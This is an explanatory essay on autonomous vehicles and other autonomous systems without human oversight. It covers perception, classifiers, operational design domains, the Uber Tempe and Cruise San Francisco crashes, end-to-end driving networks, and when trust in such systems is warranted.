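# Trusting autonomous systems that run without a human in the loop: what is required of machine perception in open environments

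## What changes when a system must act alone in a place nobody controls?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards a goal without a person approving each action. Driverless taxis, planetary rovers and some naval guns are examples. All depend on perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of what is nearby, such as a lorry ahead, a kerb on the right or a person about to cross. Road vehicles get this description largely from learned classifiers. A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a patch of a camera image, to a category and attaches a score. Engineers fit it to many labelled examples because nobody can write down rules for what a pedestrian looks like.

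A lift is automated but not autonomous. It runs all day without supervision, but it repeats a fixed routine in conditions its maker knew beforehand. *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017) reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that can change their behaviour when something unexpected happens during operation. *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Scholz and Reid, 2018) distinguishes the two by uncertainty, since fairly simple automation is enough where there is none. The distinction affects testing, because an engineer can check a lift against a list of the situations it will meet, but no such list exists for a driverless taxi.

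### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person decides. Nahavandi's example is the Patriot antimissile system, which can select a target by rules people have set but does not fire until an operator confirms. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. Once a crew has switched on the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against incoming missiles, it searches, tracks and fires by itself, and the supervisor has an abort button. A test driver in a self-driving prototype plays the same role as that supervisor.

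When a system runs out of the loop, no human approves its individual actions or is in a position to stop them. NASA's Perseverance rover operates this way each time it sets off across Mars. Nahavandi has no separate class for such machines and treats them as on-the-loop systems whose supervisor lets them run. That classification is defensible in principle, but a supervisor who cannot intervene in time has little control over the system, and several ordinary engineering constraints prevent timely intervention.

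### Why designers take the person out

Signal delay is the most obvious of these constraints. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), published by JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover. A radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to travel that far, so an operator would see a boulder some twelve minutes after the rover met it, and a command to brake would take as long again to arrive. Human planners have therefore sketched routes in advance, as chains of waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart. Between waypoints, the rover's navigation software examines the ground up to 15 metres ahead, checks each wheel separately against the height of the terrain and picks a path, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025).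 More than 90% of the rover's journey up to that point had relied on autonomous driving.

People still shape those drives by marking "keep-in" and "keep-out" areas that constrain the software, but their role is shrinking. In December 2025 an AI model chose the waypoints for two drives of 210 and 246 metres. Engineers rehearsed the commands on a virtual replica of the rover before sending them. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes a further step, an onboard planner that makes scheduling decisions on the spot. Driving on Mars is also easier in one respect, because no people or animals cross the rover's path.

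On Earth the delays are far shorter, but so is the time available to respond. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) presents answers from seven American driverless-vehicle companies about the staff who help their vehicles remotely. Among the companies that gave figures, the average one-way delay ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and the report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can already make remote driving dangerous. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, gives its median delay as 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad in *Advice, not control* (2026). A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. If the signal takes 250 milliseconds each way, the car travels 7 metres before any reply can reach it, not counting the time a person needs to understand the picture and respond.

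Links also fail, which puts a machine at risk if it needs an outside signal to be safe. Tunnels and congested networks can break a link, as can deliberate jamming. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles will typically pull over if they cannot reach a remote helper in time. Relying on navigation signals carries the same risk. Most autonomous machines use GPS, Nahavandi points out, and counterfeit GPS signals could send one in entirely the wrong direction.

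The last constraint is money. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One operator per car would have meant up to 3,000 people on shift at once, which would defeat most of the purpose of removing the driver. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to a commentary that the advocacy site Human Progress reposted, and have since loosened the rule. DARPA, the US military's research agency, takes a similar view of its own vehicles. It argues on the page for its *Assured Autonomy* research programme that heavy operator involvement severely limits what a force gains from autonomy and creates new problems in how people and machines share control.

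### Managed and open environments

These problems would not be very troubling if the machine worked in a controlled place, where the owner had spent money on the site so that the machine needed very little perception. A welding robot in a factory cell works behind a fence, and opening the gate cuts its power. Parts arrive in the same position under the same lamps. A driverless metro runs on fenced track with doors along the platform edge, so the train needs to detect little more than its own position and whether the line ahead is clear.

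An open environment is one that nobody has arranged for the machine and whose possible contents nobody can list in advance. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of expert workshops, describes such environments as impossible to confine within clear boundaries, liable to change abruptly, and sometimes containing adversaries. A street can contain mattresses, escaped horses and people in carnival costume, and low sun and spray change how all of them look. People also react to the machine itself. A pedestrian who has learned that robotaxis always yield may step out sooner than in front of a human driver. New situations keep arising even after a system has wide experience. By August 2026 Waymo had reached 15 American cities, and its cars still kept running into situations for which they had no script, as The Star reported in *Waymo is growing faster than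 ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

Designers who cannot control a system's surroundings instead specify the conditions in which it is meant to work, known as its operational design domain, or ODD. Under the draft United Nations rules that the law firm Sidley summarises in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must describe the ODD's geographic limits, the type and condition of the roads, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet. Companies can later change the ODD. In November 2026 Waymo temporarily restricted its freeway driving after a ban in California, as Digital Journal reported in *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). But an ODD limits where and when a machine operates much better than it limits what the machine encounters there. A company that keeps its vehicles off the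 road in snow still cannot prevent a sofa from falling off the lorry in front.

A vehicle that leaves its operational design domain (ODD), or suffers a fault that prevents it from driving reliably, must reach a safe state, which engineers call the minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules for autonomous vehicles, defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car can usually stop at the roadside. An aircraft cannot, so its designers must find another stable state, such as a landing at a preselected site. Both systems must also detect when they need to stop or land, which depends on perception if the cause is unexpected fog or an unmapped closure.

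Research on these problems came to be called "trusted autonomy" in the mid-2010s. Abbass, Leu and Merrick (2016), in *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy in Big Data*, defined it as a scientific and engineering field and conjectured that lack of trust was the main obstacle to autonomous machines. Nahavandi called lack of trust the greatest technical barrier for systems with a human on the loop. The 2018 volume by Abbass, Scholz and Reid brought together work from artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy. DARPA's programme took up the engineering side. The agency observed that existing safety standards had developed mainly around systems with a human in the loop, and that assurance methods were based on the assumption that a system stops learning once it enters service. Its alternative was "continual assurance", which begins with a provisional safety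 case at design time and keeps checking and updating it during operation.

### What the absent person used to do

Under California's rules, a test driver must monitor the driving environment, supervise the vehicle's performance and be able to take over immediately. This job requires three separate abilities: noticing that something is out of the ordinary, judging what it means for the next few seconds, and taking control if the machine is about to make a mistake.

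People do the first two so easily that they hardly seem like skills. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich gave the example of a newspaper drifting across the road. A human driver sees it and carries on. A classifier trained in the usual way assigns every object to one of the categories it was trained on, perhaps a thousand of them, so it gives the newspaper one of those labels. This is dangerous because the rest of the system receives an ordinary label, with no indication that it should slow down. Removing the human driver also doesn't lower the standard of driving the public may expect. UN News (2026) reported that the international rules on driverless vehicles adopted by a UN forum in June 2026 require them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

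### From sensor to plan

The machine replaces those abilities with a chain of processing steps that repeats many times a second. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 40 km/h down a residential street on refuse-collection day. A woman steps off the pavement 35 metres ahead, pulling a wheeled bin.

The sensors produce only numbers. Cameras record colour and brightness, lidar (a laser range-finder) returns a cloud of points with distances, and radar measures how fast things are approaching. Detection is the step that picks out a cluster of pixels and points as an object and draws a box around it. It can miss an object that is there (a missed detection) or draw a box around something that doesn't matter, such as a puff of steam from a drain (a false alarm). The detector gives each candidate a score, and engineers set the score at which a candidate counts as real. Lowering it reduces misses but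 increases false alarms, which are also dangerous because a car that brakes hard for steam may be hit from behind.

The classifier then labels the box as a pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or street furniture. What it can recognise depends on its training data, the labelled examples engineers used to build it. If those examples include thousands of people walking but very few half hidden behind bins, the classifier may give a half-hidden person a low "pedestrian" score, or label the box as street furniture.

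Tracking links the boxes from one moment to the next into a single object with a history, from which the system estimates that the woman is moving towards the car's lane at 1.2 metres a second. Prediction extends that movement forward. She is 3 metres from the car's path and will enter it in two and a half seconds, and the car will get there in a little over three at its present speed. The planner compares the options and selects braking. At a gentle 3 metres per second squared, the car stops in about 21 metres, well short of her. If the classifier had labelled the pair as a bin, the predictor might have predicted no movement, and the planner might have kept the car at the same speed.

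Writers divide the chain differently. Nahavandi uses three units, which handle sensing and perception, decision, and execution, while the JPL roboticist Vandi Verma lists perception, localisation (knowing where the vehicle is), planning and control. Some developers now train a single network to cover several steps. The work is the same however it is divided, and later steps use the output of earlier ones.

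### How much of the person remains

Having "no human in the loop" is a matter of degree. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned use remote assistance, in which distant staff answer a vehicle's questions without driving it. California's rules distinguish remote assistants, who may offer information, advice or a revised goal when a vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, from remote drivers, who steer or brake in real time. Waymo's assistants only advise, and its cars may reject the advice, but an American team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle, as The Star reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, argued in 2012 that people supervise every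 autonomous system at some level and recommended that the military stop ranking machines by "levels of autonomy".

It is harder to establish how much help the cars need, because all seven companies declined to disclose how often their staff step in. The commentary on Human Progress takes Waymo's ratio of 70 staff to 3,000 cars as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input. The ratio rules out remote control of the whole fleet, but it doesn't show that requests for help are rare. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, enough to handle about 700,000 one-minute requests. Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week at the time, so its staff could have handled more than one request per ride. The actual number of requests may be far lower.

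How help starts matters more than how much is given. Waymo's assistants respond to requests from a car's software rather than watching the cars continuously. People can still make some of the judgments and occasionally take over, but the software must first detect that it needs help. If it misreads a scene with high confidence, nothing triggers a request.

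## Why does so much hang on the classifier?

A confident misreading can do harm because later steps in the software rely on the label to predict what the object will do next. Once the software has labelled something a cyclist, it assumes that the thing has a rider and will probably keep moving along the road, without working this out separately. If the label is wrong, those assumptions can be wrong too.

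The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documented in detail how much depended on the classifier in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software sorted objects into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other". It generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and it could assume the same of a bicycle. It had no such default for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it might predict a crossing from the pedestrian's measured speed if the label "pedestrian" persisted. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

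The label also determines which traffic rules apply. In California, a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must take due care and slow down or do whatever else the pedestrian's safety requires, a duty the driver doesn't have towards a shopping trolley (rule quoted in Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*).

### Correct about the wrong world

The planner works only with the description that perception gives it. Suppose its designers adopt a simple rule: the car may travel at speed *v* only if

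*vτ* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*

where *τ* is the delay before the brakes act, *a* is the braking rate and *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. At 40 km/h, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the left side comes to about 16 metres. An engineer can prove that a car with working brakes that always obeys this rule will never run into a stationary obstacle. But *d* comes from perception. If the detector misses a man kneeling 12 metres ahead to tie his shoelace, and the nearest object on record is a van 60 metres away, the planner uses 60. The inequality holds and the car hits the man, although the proof contains no mistake.

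Sifakis (2018) explains in *Autonomous Systems* that engineers who want guarantees begin by modelling how the machine behaves when everything works, assuming flawless sensors and perception. They then list the ways reality could depart from the model and add a means of detecting and recovering from each. Sifakis reports that this has worked for small, centralised systems, but it is much harder for a car on an open road because the effect of each failure depends on what is happening around the car. Learned components also make the initial model harder to build, since engineers have to treat them as black boxes.

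Sifakis also complains that the debate about autonomous vehicles is almost entirely about AI and learning, at the expense of other design problems. This warning is useful because in both accidents described below, perception went wrong and other parts of the design turned the error into an injury.

### The missing specification

Engineers check ordinary software against a specification, which states what the program must do. A square-root function is easy to check because anyone can square the result and compare it with the original number. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the car industry's standard for the functional safety of electronics and software, ISO 26262, calls for engineers to specify every component's behaviour fully and then verify each stage of the design against that specification. The paper argues that pedestrian recognition can't be fully specified this way,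 because rules capture a category like "pedestrian" only in part and examples have to supply the rest.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, shows how hard it is to define a pedestrian. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. An engineer who changes "pedestrian" to "person" to include them finds that "person" is defined as "human", and is no closer to a usable definition. The white paper acknowledges that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness. The problem is worse for perception because the software receives pixels, and a word like "human" is very far removed from an array of pixels. Streets also contain many awkward cases, such as a mannequin outside a shop, a child on her father's shoulders or a cyclist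 pushing a bike.

So examples stand in for the specification, and engineers disagree about whether that is acceptable. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) holds that a training set "is not an adequate substitute for a specification". Training adjusts the classifier until it fits the examples, so a good score on them is no evidence of how it will handle other inputs. Delseny and colleagues accept that data may sometimes be the only way to state what the software should do. They conclude that the dataset is part of the specification and must meet the same standards, including correctness and completeness. In practice the two positions are close, because Delseny and colleagues also concede that it may be impossible to build a dataset of images from an open environment that represents everything the system will meet. Nobody could then show that a collection of street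 scenes is complete in the way a specification should be.

So nobody can fully verify the classifier either, and *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that perception testing is in general incomplete. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommends relaxing the demand for a complete specification and requiring partial ones where possible. Some partial specifications are easy to write. For instance, a vehicle does not turn into a bicycle within a second, and a person lying in the road still exists when the camera loses sight of her. A program can check such rules continuously, even though they don't define what a person looks like. The Tempe car's labels broke the first rule, and a Cruise robotaxi's record of its surroundings broke the second.

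### Errors by their effect

The causes of misclassification are a separate subject. For the planner, what matters is how the description differs from the street.

| Error | What the planner receives | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Nothing | The car keeps its speed towards a person |
| Wrong category | An object with the wrong expected motion and rules | The car passes close to a child it has recorded as a bollard |
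| Flickering category | A forecast that changes from moment to moment | The car reacts late, or brakes and releases repeatedly |
| Wrong attribute | The right object with a wrong position, speed or size | The car brakes too late or chooses the wrong manoeuvre |
| Object that is not there | An obstacle on a clear road | The car brakes hard and the driver behind runs into it |

A classifier's accuracy is the share of labels it gets right. It reflects only wrong labels and counts them all equally. Calling a van a lorry rarely changes what the car should do, but calling a cyclist a parked motorcycle could kill someone. How long an error lasts also matters. If a detector misses a pedestrian for a tenth of a second, a good tracker can estimate where she is from her last known position, but not for long.

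Errors of one kind also affect how designers handle the others. To stop a car from braking for obstacles that aren't there, engineers are tempted to make it wait for confirmation before it reacts, which delays its response when the obstacle is real.

### Tempe, March 2018

Uber's test car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 71 km/h on a lit road at night with a safety driver behind the wheel. A woman pushing a bicycle started to walk across where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The NTSB reconstructed what the software recorded from then on.

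| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
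| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It also treated her as a new object each time its label for her changed, and discarded its record of where she had been. Without earlier positions it had no evidence of movement, so it generally predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the label was wrong, and the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane with the traffic. She was walking across the road into the car's lane, which the software did not predict until 1.2 seconds before impact.

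The sensors had been measuring her position for most of that time. If the software had connected those positions, they would have shown an object crossing the road, however it was classified. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators had occasionally encountered pedestrians doing this.

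The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped the car in time by braking fully as late as about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software recognised the emergency almost a second after that point. It then delayed its response, because Uber's engineers had worried about violent braking for hazards that did not exist. Whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the safety driver a chance to act. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash altogether. Hard braking could no longer prevent this crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, killing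 her at the scene.

The NTSB wrote that identifying objects is hard, and that a company testing an unfinished system should expect mistakes like this misclassification and provide other layers of protection. Uber had removed one such layer by switching off the Volvo's factory emergency braking, whose radar could have interfered with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

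Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the label changed. It also made the software consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere, and gradually removed the one-second delay, without any reported rise in false hard braking. When the company re-ran the crash in simulation, the new software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. A test of one known scenario by the software's own developer is weak evidence of safety in general. Still, keeping the history did not require a better classifier, and it would have made the same changes of label much less harmful.

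### San Francisco, October 2023

Uber's design relied on a person as its last resort, but nobody was on board the Cruise robotaxi involved in an accident in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, released a law firm's report on the accident with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent attached (Cruise, 2024). Much of what follows comes from that analysis.

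A woman crossing the street against the signal cleared a robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h. The robotaxi was travelling slightly behind the Nissan and had been tracking both. Almost two seconds before the collision, its forecasts of their paths were consistent with one, but the planner checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path, not for a collision between the woman and the Nissan.

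The Nissan carried the woman forward and threw her into the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. By then the software was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. It last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact, and it braked because it had detected "occupied space" ahead. The car had slowed only from 31 to 30 km/h when it hit her. Exponent calculated that a braking command at the moment she landed would have prevented contact, but also that a human driver would probably not have avoided her. Koopman gives the first finding more weight because the industry commonly advertises its cars' fast reactions.

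The car then ran over her and stopped. Its next move also depended on a classification, this time of the collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either kept the car in place or pulled it out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the contact occurred and how severe it seemed. It determined the point of contact from tracking data from just before impact. The woman was so close and so low that only her raised leg, bent towards the adjacent lane, was in the lidar's view. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which triggered a less drastic response than a frontal impact would have.

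About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started moving again to pull over. It dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped when its wheel sensors detected one wheel turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault.

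Cruise's cars reached a minimal risk condition by pulling over. In this case the fallback relied on the same faulty representation of the car's surroundings that had made it necessary, and on a map that had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not treat its position as a suitable place to stop.

Exponent found that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the decision to pull over, because the collision software treated every object that was not a motor vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. That was a sensible precaution against wrong labels, but it did not protect against a wrong position. Koopman points out that the software had recently tracked a pedestrian a few feet away, she had been hit, and she had then disappeared from its record. In his view, this history alone should have kept the car still until a remote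 assistant approved any movement. Cruise's remote staff did connect within about five seconds of the impact and heard the bumps, but the car was already pulling over by then. Exponent and Koopman agree that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact, and Exponent adds that such a driver would have investigated before driving on.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles, so the company could easily have kept operating without encountering the problem. In January 2025, NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, closed its investigation into the cars' caution around pedestrians (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

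### When one network does the whole job

Uber and Cruise built their software as a series of modules that passed explicit results to one another. By 2026 end-to-end driving networks had become common. Such a network turns sensor data into a path, or into steering and braking commands. Engineers train it as a whole, often on recordings of human driving. People use the term "end-to-end" loosely, and Exponent applies it to Cruise's prediction module, which was one component among several.

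An end-to-end driving network never has to output the label "pedestrian". It represents a woman pushing a bicycle as a long list of numbers, some of which may resemble the pattern for people and some the pattern for bicycles. Later layers use whatever in that list helped reproduce good driving during training. The category is still implicit in a sense, because the network must respond differently to a person and a plastic bag.

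The Tempe crash shows why end-to-end training is attractive. The sensors had supplied the information that would have saved the woman, but it was lost between two modules when a label changed. A network trained as a whole has no such boundary, and if it ignores useful evidence of motion during training, it drives worse and the training process corrects it. End-to-end training can also weight errors by how much they affect driving. A detector trained separately may incur the same penalty for missing a parked car far behind as for missing a cyclist just ahead, whereas a network trained on the quality of its driving incurs a larger penalty for missing the cyclist.

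But investigators also found the fault at the boundary. The NTSB could follow the crash moment by moment because Uber's software had recorded a label and a forecast at each step, and Uber could then repair the specific rule that discarded the history. If a purely end-to-end car had hit the same woman, the log might have held only the sensor data and a planned path straight ahead. Engineers could not tell from such a log whether the network had missed her, mistaken her for a lamp post or predicted that she would stop. They could retrain the network on similar scenes but would struggle to tell whether they had removed the cause.

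Testing becomes harder for a related reason. A network that fails to register people on the pavement will drive well until one of them steps off. Testers who can observe only the driving won't discover a miss until it affects the driving, whereas they can count every person a separate detector misses, including the great majority who never come near the car. Specification also becomes harder, because the examples now have to define good driving in general as well as what a pedestrian is. Engineers lose even the limited proof about braking distance, because the network has no explicit *d* to put into the inequality.

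Many of these drawbacks shrink if developers train the network as a whole but have it also produce intermediate results, such as boxes around objects or a map of occupied space. Testers can score those results against labelled scenes, but the driving may not depend on them. A network might draw an accurate box around a cyclist while choosing its path from other internal signals. Engineers can investigate this by digitally removing the cyclist and checking whether the path changes, although each test covers only one situation.

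The dispute is largely about whether accurate perception, measured by itself, predicts safe driving. The Tempe crash partly supports both sides. Scoring the labels for accuracy would not have revealed that the system discarded the woman's tracking history when it changed her label, but without the recorded labels nobody could have traced the fault so directly. Being unable to measure perception separately seems the more serious drawback for a car with nobody on board to compensate. Uber fixed the problem of the discarded history and kept its modules, but a developer whose network has no intermediate outputs must find some other way to show what its car can detect.

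## When is trust in such a system justified, for its designers and for its users?

Uber's engineers, the safety driver and the woman crossing the road in Tempe all depended on the same perception software, but they had very different opportunities to learn how it behaved. To judge whether any of them was justified in depending on it, we have to distinguish three things that we confuse in everyday speech.

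Lee and See's influential 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is an act, such as getting into a robotaxi or stepping onto a crossing in front of one. Trustworthiness is the system's ability to do what the person is counting on it to do.

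People's reported trust in a system is a poor guide to what they will do. Someone who distrusts robotaxis may still take one because the last bus has gone. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, note that operators with a heavy workload tend to rely on an automated assistant even when they don't trust it. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, cite an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised people's reported trust without a corresponding change in their behaviour. They recommend that designers focus more on getting people to use a system appropriately than on how much trust people express.

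Trust is justified when evidence supports relying on the system for a particular task in particular conditions. For example, a car that drives well on dry streets may be dangerous in fog.

### Too much trust and too little

In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it). Lee and See link misuse to trusting a system more than its capabilities warrant, and disuse to trusting it less. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

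False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and they often occur because designers ignore how rare the danger is when they set the alarm's sensitivity. Suppose a fault occurs on one trip in 10,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but sounds on 1% of fault-free trips. About 99 out of 100 alarms will be false, and people will soon ignore all of them.

Lee and See call the match between trust and capability calibration. They add that trust should change about as much as capability does (resolution) and attach to the right function at the right moment (specificity). A rider's trust has poor resolution if she feels equally safe in every company's cars, and poor specificity if she stays just as confident when fog comes down, though she may have no way of knowing how much the fog affects the sensors.

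Even well-calibrated trust can be a matter of luck. A passenger might trust a robotaxi because its seats are clean and its screen looks expensive, and the car might happen to drive very well. She would have trusted a car that drove badly just as much if it had the same interior. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) would call her trust unwarranted, because the quality of the driving did not cause it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction and notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

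On Jacovi and Miller's account, trust always concerns a contract, a stated or implied commitment about what the system will do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. "Drives safely" is too vague to be a useful contract. Engineers can test whether a car "yields to pedestrians on dry, lit streets at up to 50 km/h", and this wording also makes clear that the commitment does not cover snow.

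Jacovi and Miller propose an experiment to tell whether trust is warranted. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure again. If trust stays the same, it did not come from the system's capability.

### Is "trust" the right word for a machine?

Some philosophers would say that people can rely on autonomous systems but cannot trust them. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in 1986. A stool that breaks may hurt the person relying on it, but it has not betrayed them, because it had no intentions towards them. A robotaxi has no intentions towards its passengers either, so on this view it cannot betray them.

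Jacovi and Miller reply that people do attribute intentions to AI systems, so "reliance" does not describe how people relate to these systems. This explains why people speak of "trust", but it doesn't show that the attitude makes sense. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, treats an AI system as a tool that turns inputs into outputs, and wants developers to correct the public when people imagine it is anything more. Any betrayal comes from the people who build and deploy the tool.

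Shen's view fits driverless cars better. A company that tells the public its cars yield to pedestrians has made a promise, and it can betray people by hiding evidence that they don't. A passenger has to be right both about the company's honesty and about whether the cars do yield, since an honest company may still have a poor detector. But philosophers who object to the phrase "trust in the car" can replace it with "reliance on the car", and the evidence needed to justify it stays the same.

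### Reliance as a decision

Shen expresses trustworthiness as the probability that a system will keep its contract, given everything known about its behaviour. That probability alone doesn't settle whether to rely on the system, because the stakes matter too. A simple rule is to rely on it when

*pH* < *B*

where *p* is the probability of failure, *H* is the average harm a failure causes, and *B* is the benefit over the next best option.

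Suppose a hospital could send blood samples across town by autonomous drone. A courier costs £20 more per trip, even after allowing for accidents the courier's van might cause. The drone fails if its perception software picks an unsafe emergency landing site. Each failure destroys £10,000 worth of equipment, and one in 50 badly injures someone on the ground, a harm the hospital values at £4.5 million. The average harm per failure is therefore £10,000 plus £90,000, or £100,000. If the drone fails once in 10,000 flights, the expected harm is £10 a flight. That is less than £20, so the hospital should use the drone. The break-even point is one failure in 5,000 flights.

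Now suppose the figure of one in 10,000 comes from summer trials. The engineers think it is probably right, but they see a 20% chance that autumn mist and wet roofs raise the true rate to one in 1,000. The average of the two rates, weighted by their likelihood, is 2.8 failures in 10,000 flights. The expected harm rises to £28 a flight, so the hospital should keep using the courier, even though the most likely failure rate hasn't changed.

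More evidence could reverse the decision again. If the drone completed 1,000 autumn flights without a failure, the chance that the worse rate was correct would fall to about 9% and the expected harm to about £18. Alternatively, the hospital could reduce the harm by choosing a route over a lake, where a failure would mean losing only the equipment. Even at the worse rate, the expected harm would then be £10.

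Trust is harder to justify when nobody can defend a figure such as 20%. Shen distinguishes between estimating a system's behaviour from samples of the conditions it will meet and inferring it from tests in other conditions. In an open environment, engineers always have to infer some of the behaviour, because they can't sample situations that have not arisen yet. A cautious hospital might then require the drone to pass at the worst believable failure rate. If that rate is one in 1,000, the expected harm is £100 a flight and the drone stays on the ground. But someone can always imagine a worse rate, so a strict version of this rule would block every new system, including those safer than what they replace. A better policy is to start where a failure does little damage and expand as the evidence improves.

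Organisations often use a table instead of this calculation. Hobbs and colleagues reproduce the US military's table, which ranks hazards by likelihood and severity. An "improbable" death and a "frequent" trivial injury both count as medium risk. In NASA's version, the lowest probability category covers everything below 20%. Applied to single flights, it would put one failure in 10,000 and one in 1,000 in the same category, although the hospital should fly in the first case and not in the second.

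### What each person can find out

The inequality also does not specify whose harm counts. If the hospital considered only its own £10,000 loss, it would gain from flying as long as the drone failed less than once in 500 flights. At a rate of one failure in 500 flights, the total expected harm would be £200 a flight, nearly all of it borne by people on the ground. Liability law can narrow this gap by making the operator pay for injuries. Without it, whoever decides whether to rely on the system may have the least reason to be careful.

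People also have very different evidence to go on.

| Person | What they can learn from | What they stand to lose | How they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Test results, internal data, running the software at will | Reputation, job, the employer's money | Hold back the release |
| Operating company | Fleet records, incidents, requests for remote help | Money, permits, reputation | Take the cars off the road |
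| Passenger | Their own rides, the display, published figures | Life and health | Travel another way |
| Bystander | A few seconds' view of the car, published figures | Life and health | Stay off the street |

Lee and See list three kinds of information that support trust: how a system has performed, how it works, and what its designers intended it for. They report that trust based on only one of these can be fragile. A designer has access to all three. A passenger knows mainly that earlier rides went well, which is much weaker evidence than it feels. If a car fails seriously once in 10,000 rides, a passenger still has a 99% chance of 100 rides without trouble. If it fails once in a million rides, the chance is 99.99%. After 100 good rides, she therefore still has almost no evidence about which kind of car she is in.

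For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China and took 22 rides themselves. One user saw the words "sensor lost" on the dashboard and did not know what they meant. On one of the researchers' own rides, the car slowed abnormally, and the researcher wanted to get out but could not see an emergency button. She eventually reached customer service through a phone icon on the screen. A remote safety driver then stopped the car, but nobody explained afterwards what had gone wrong.

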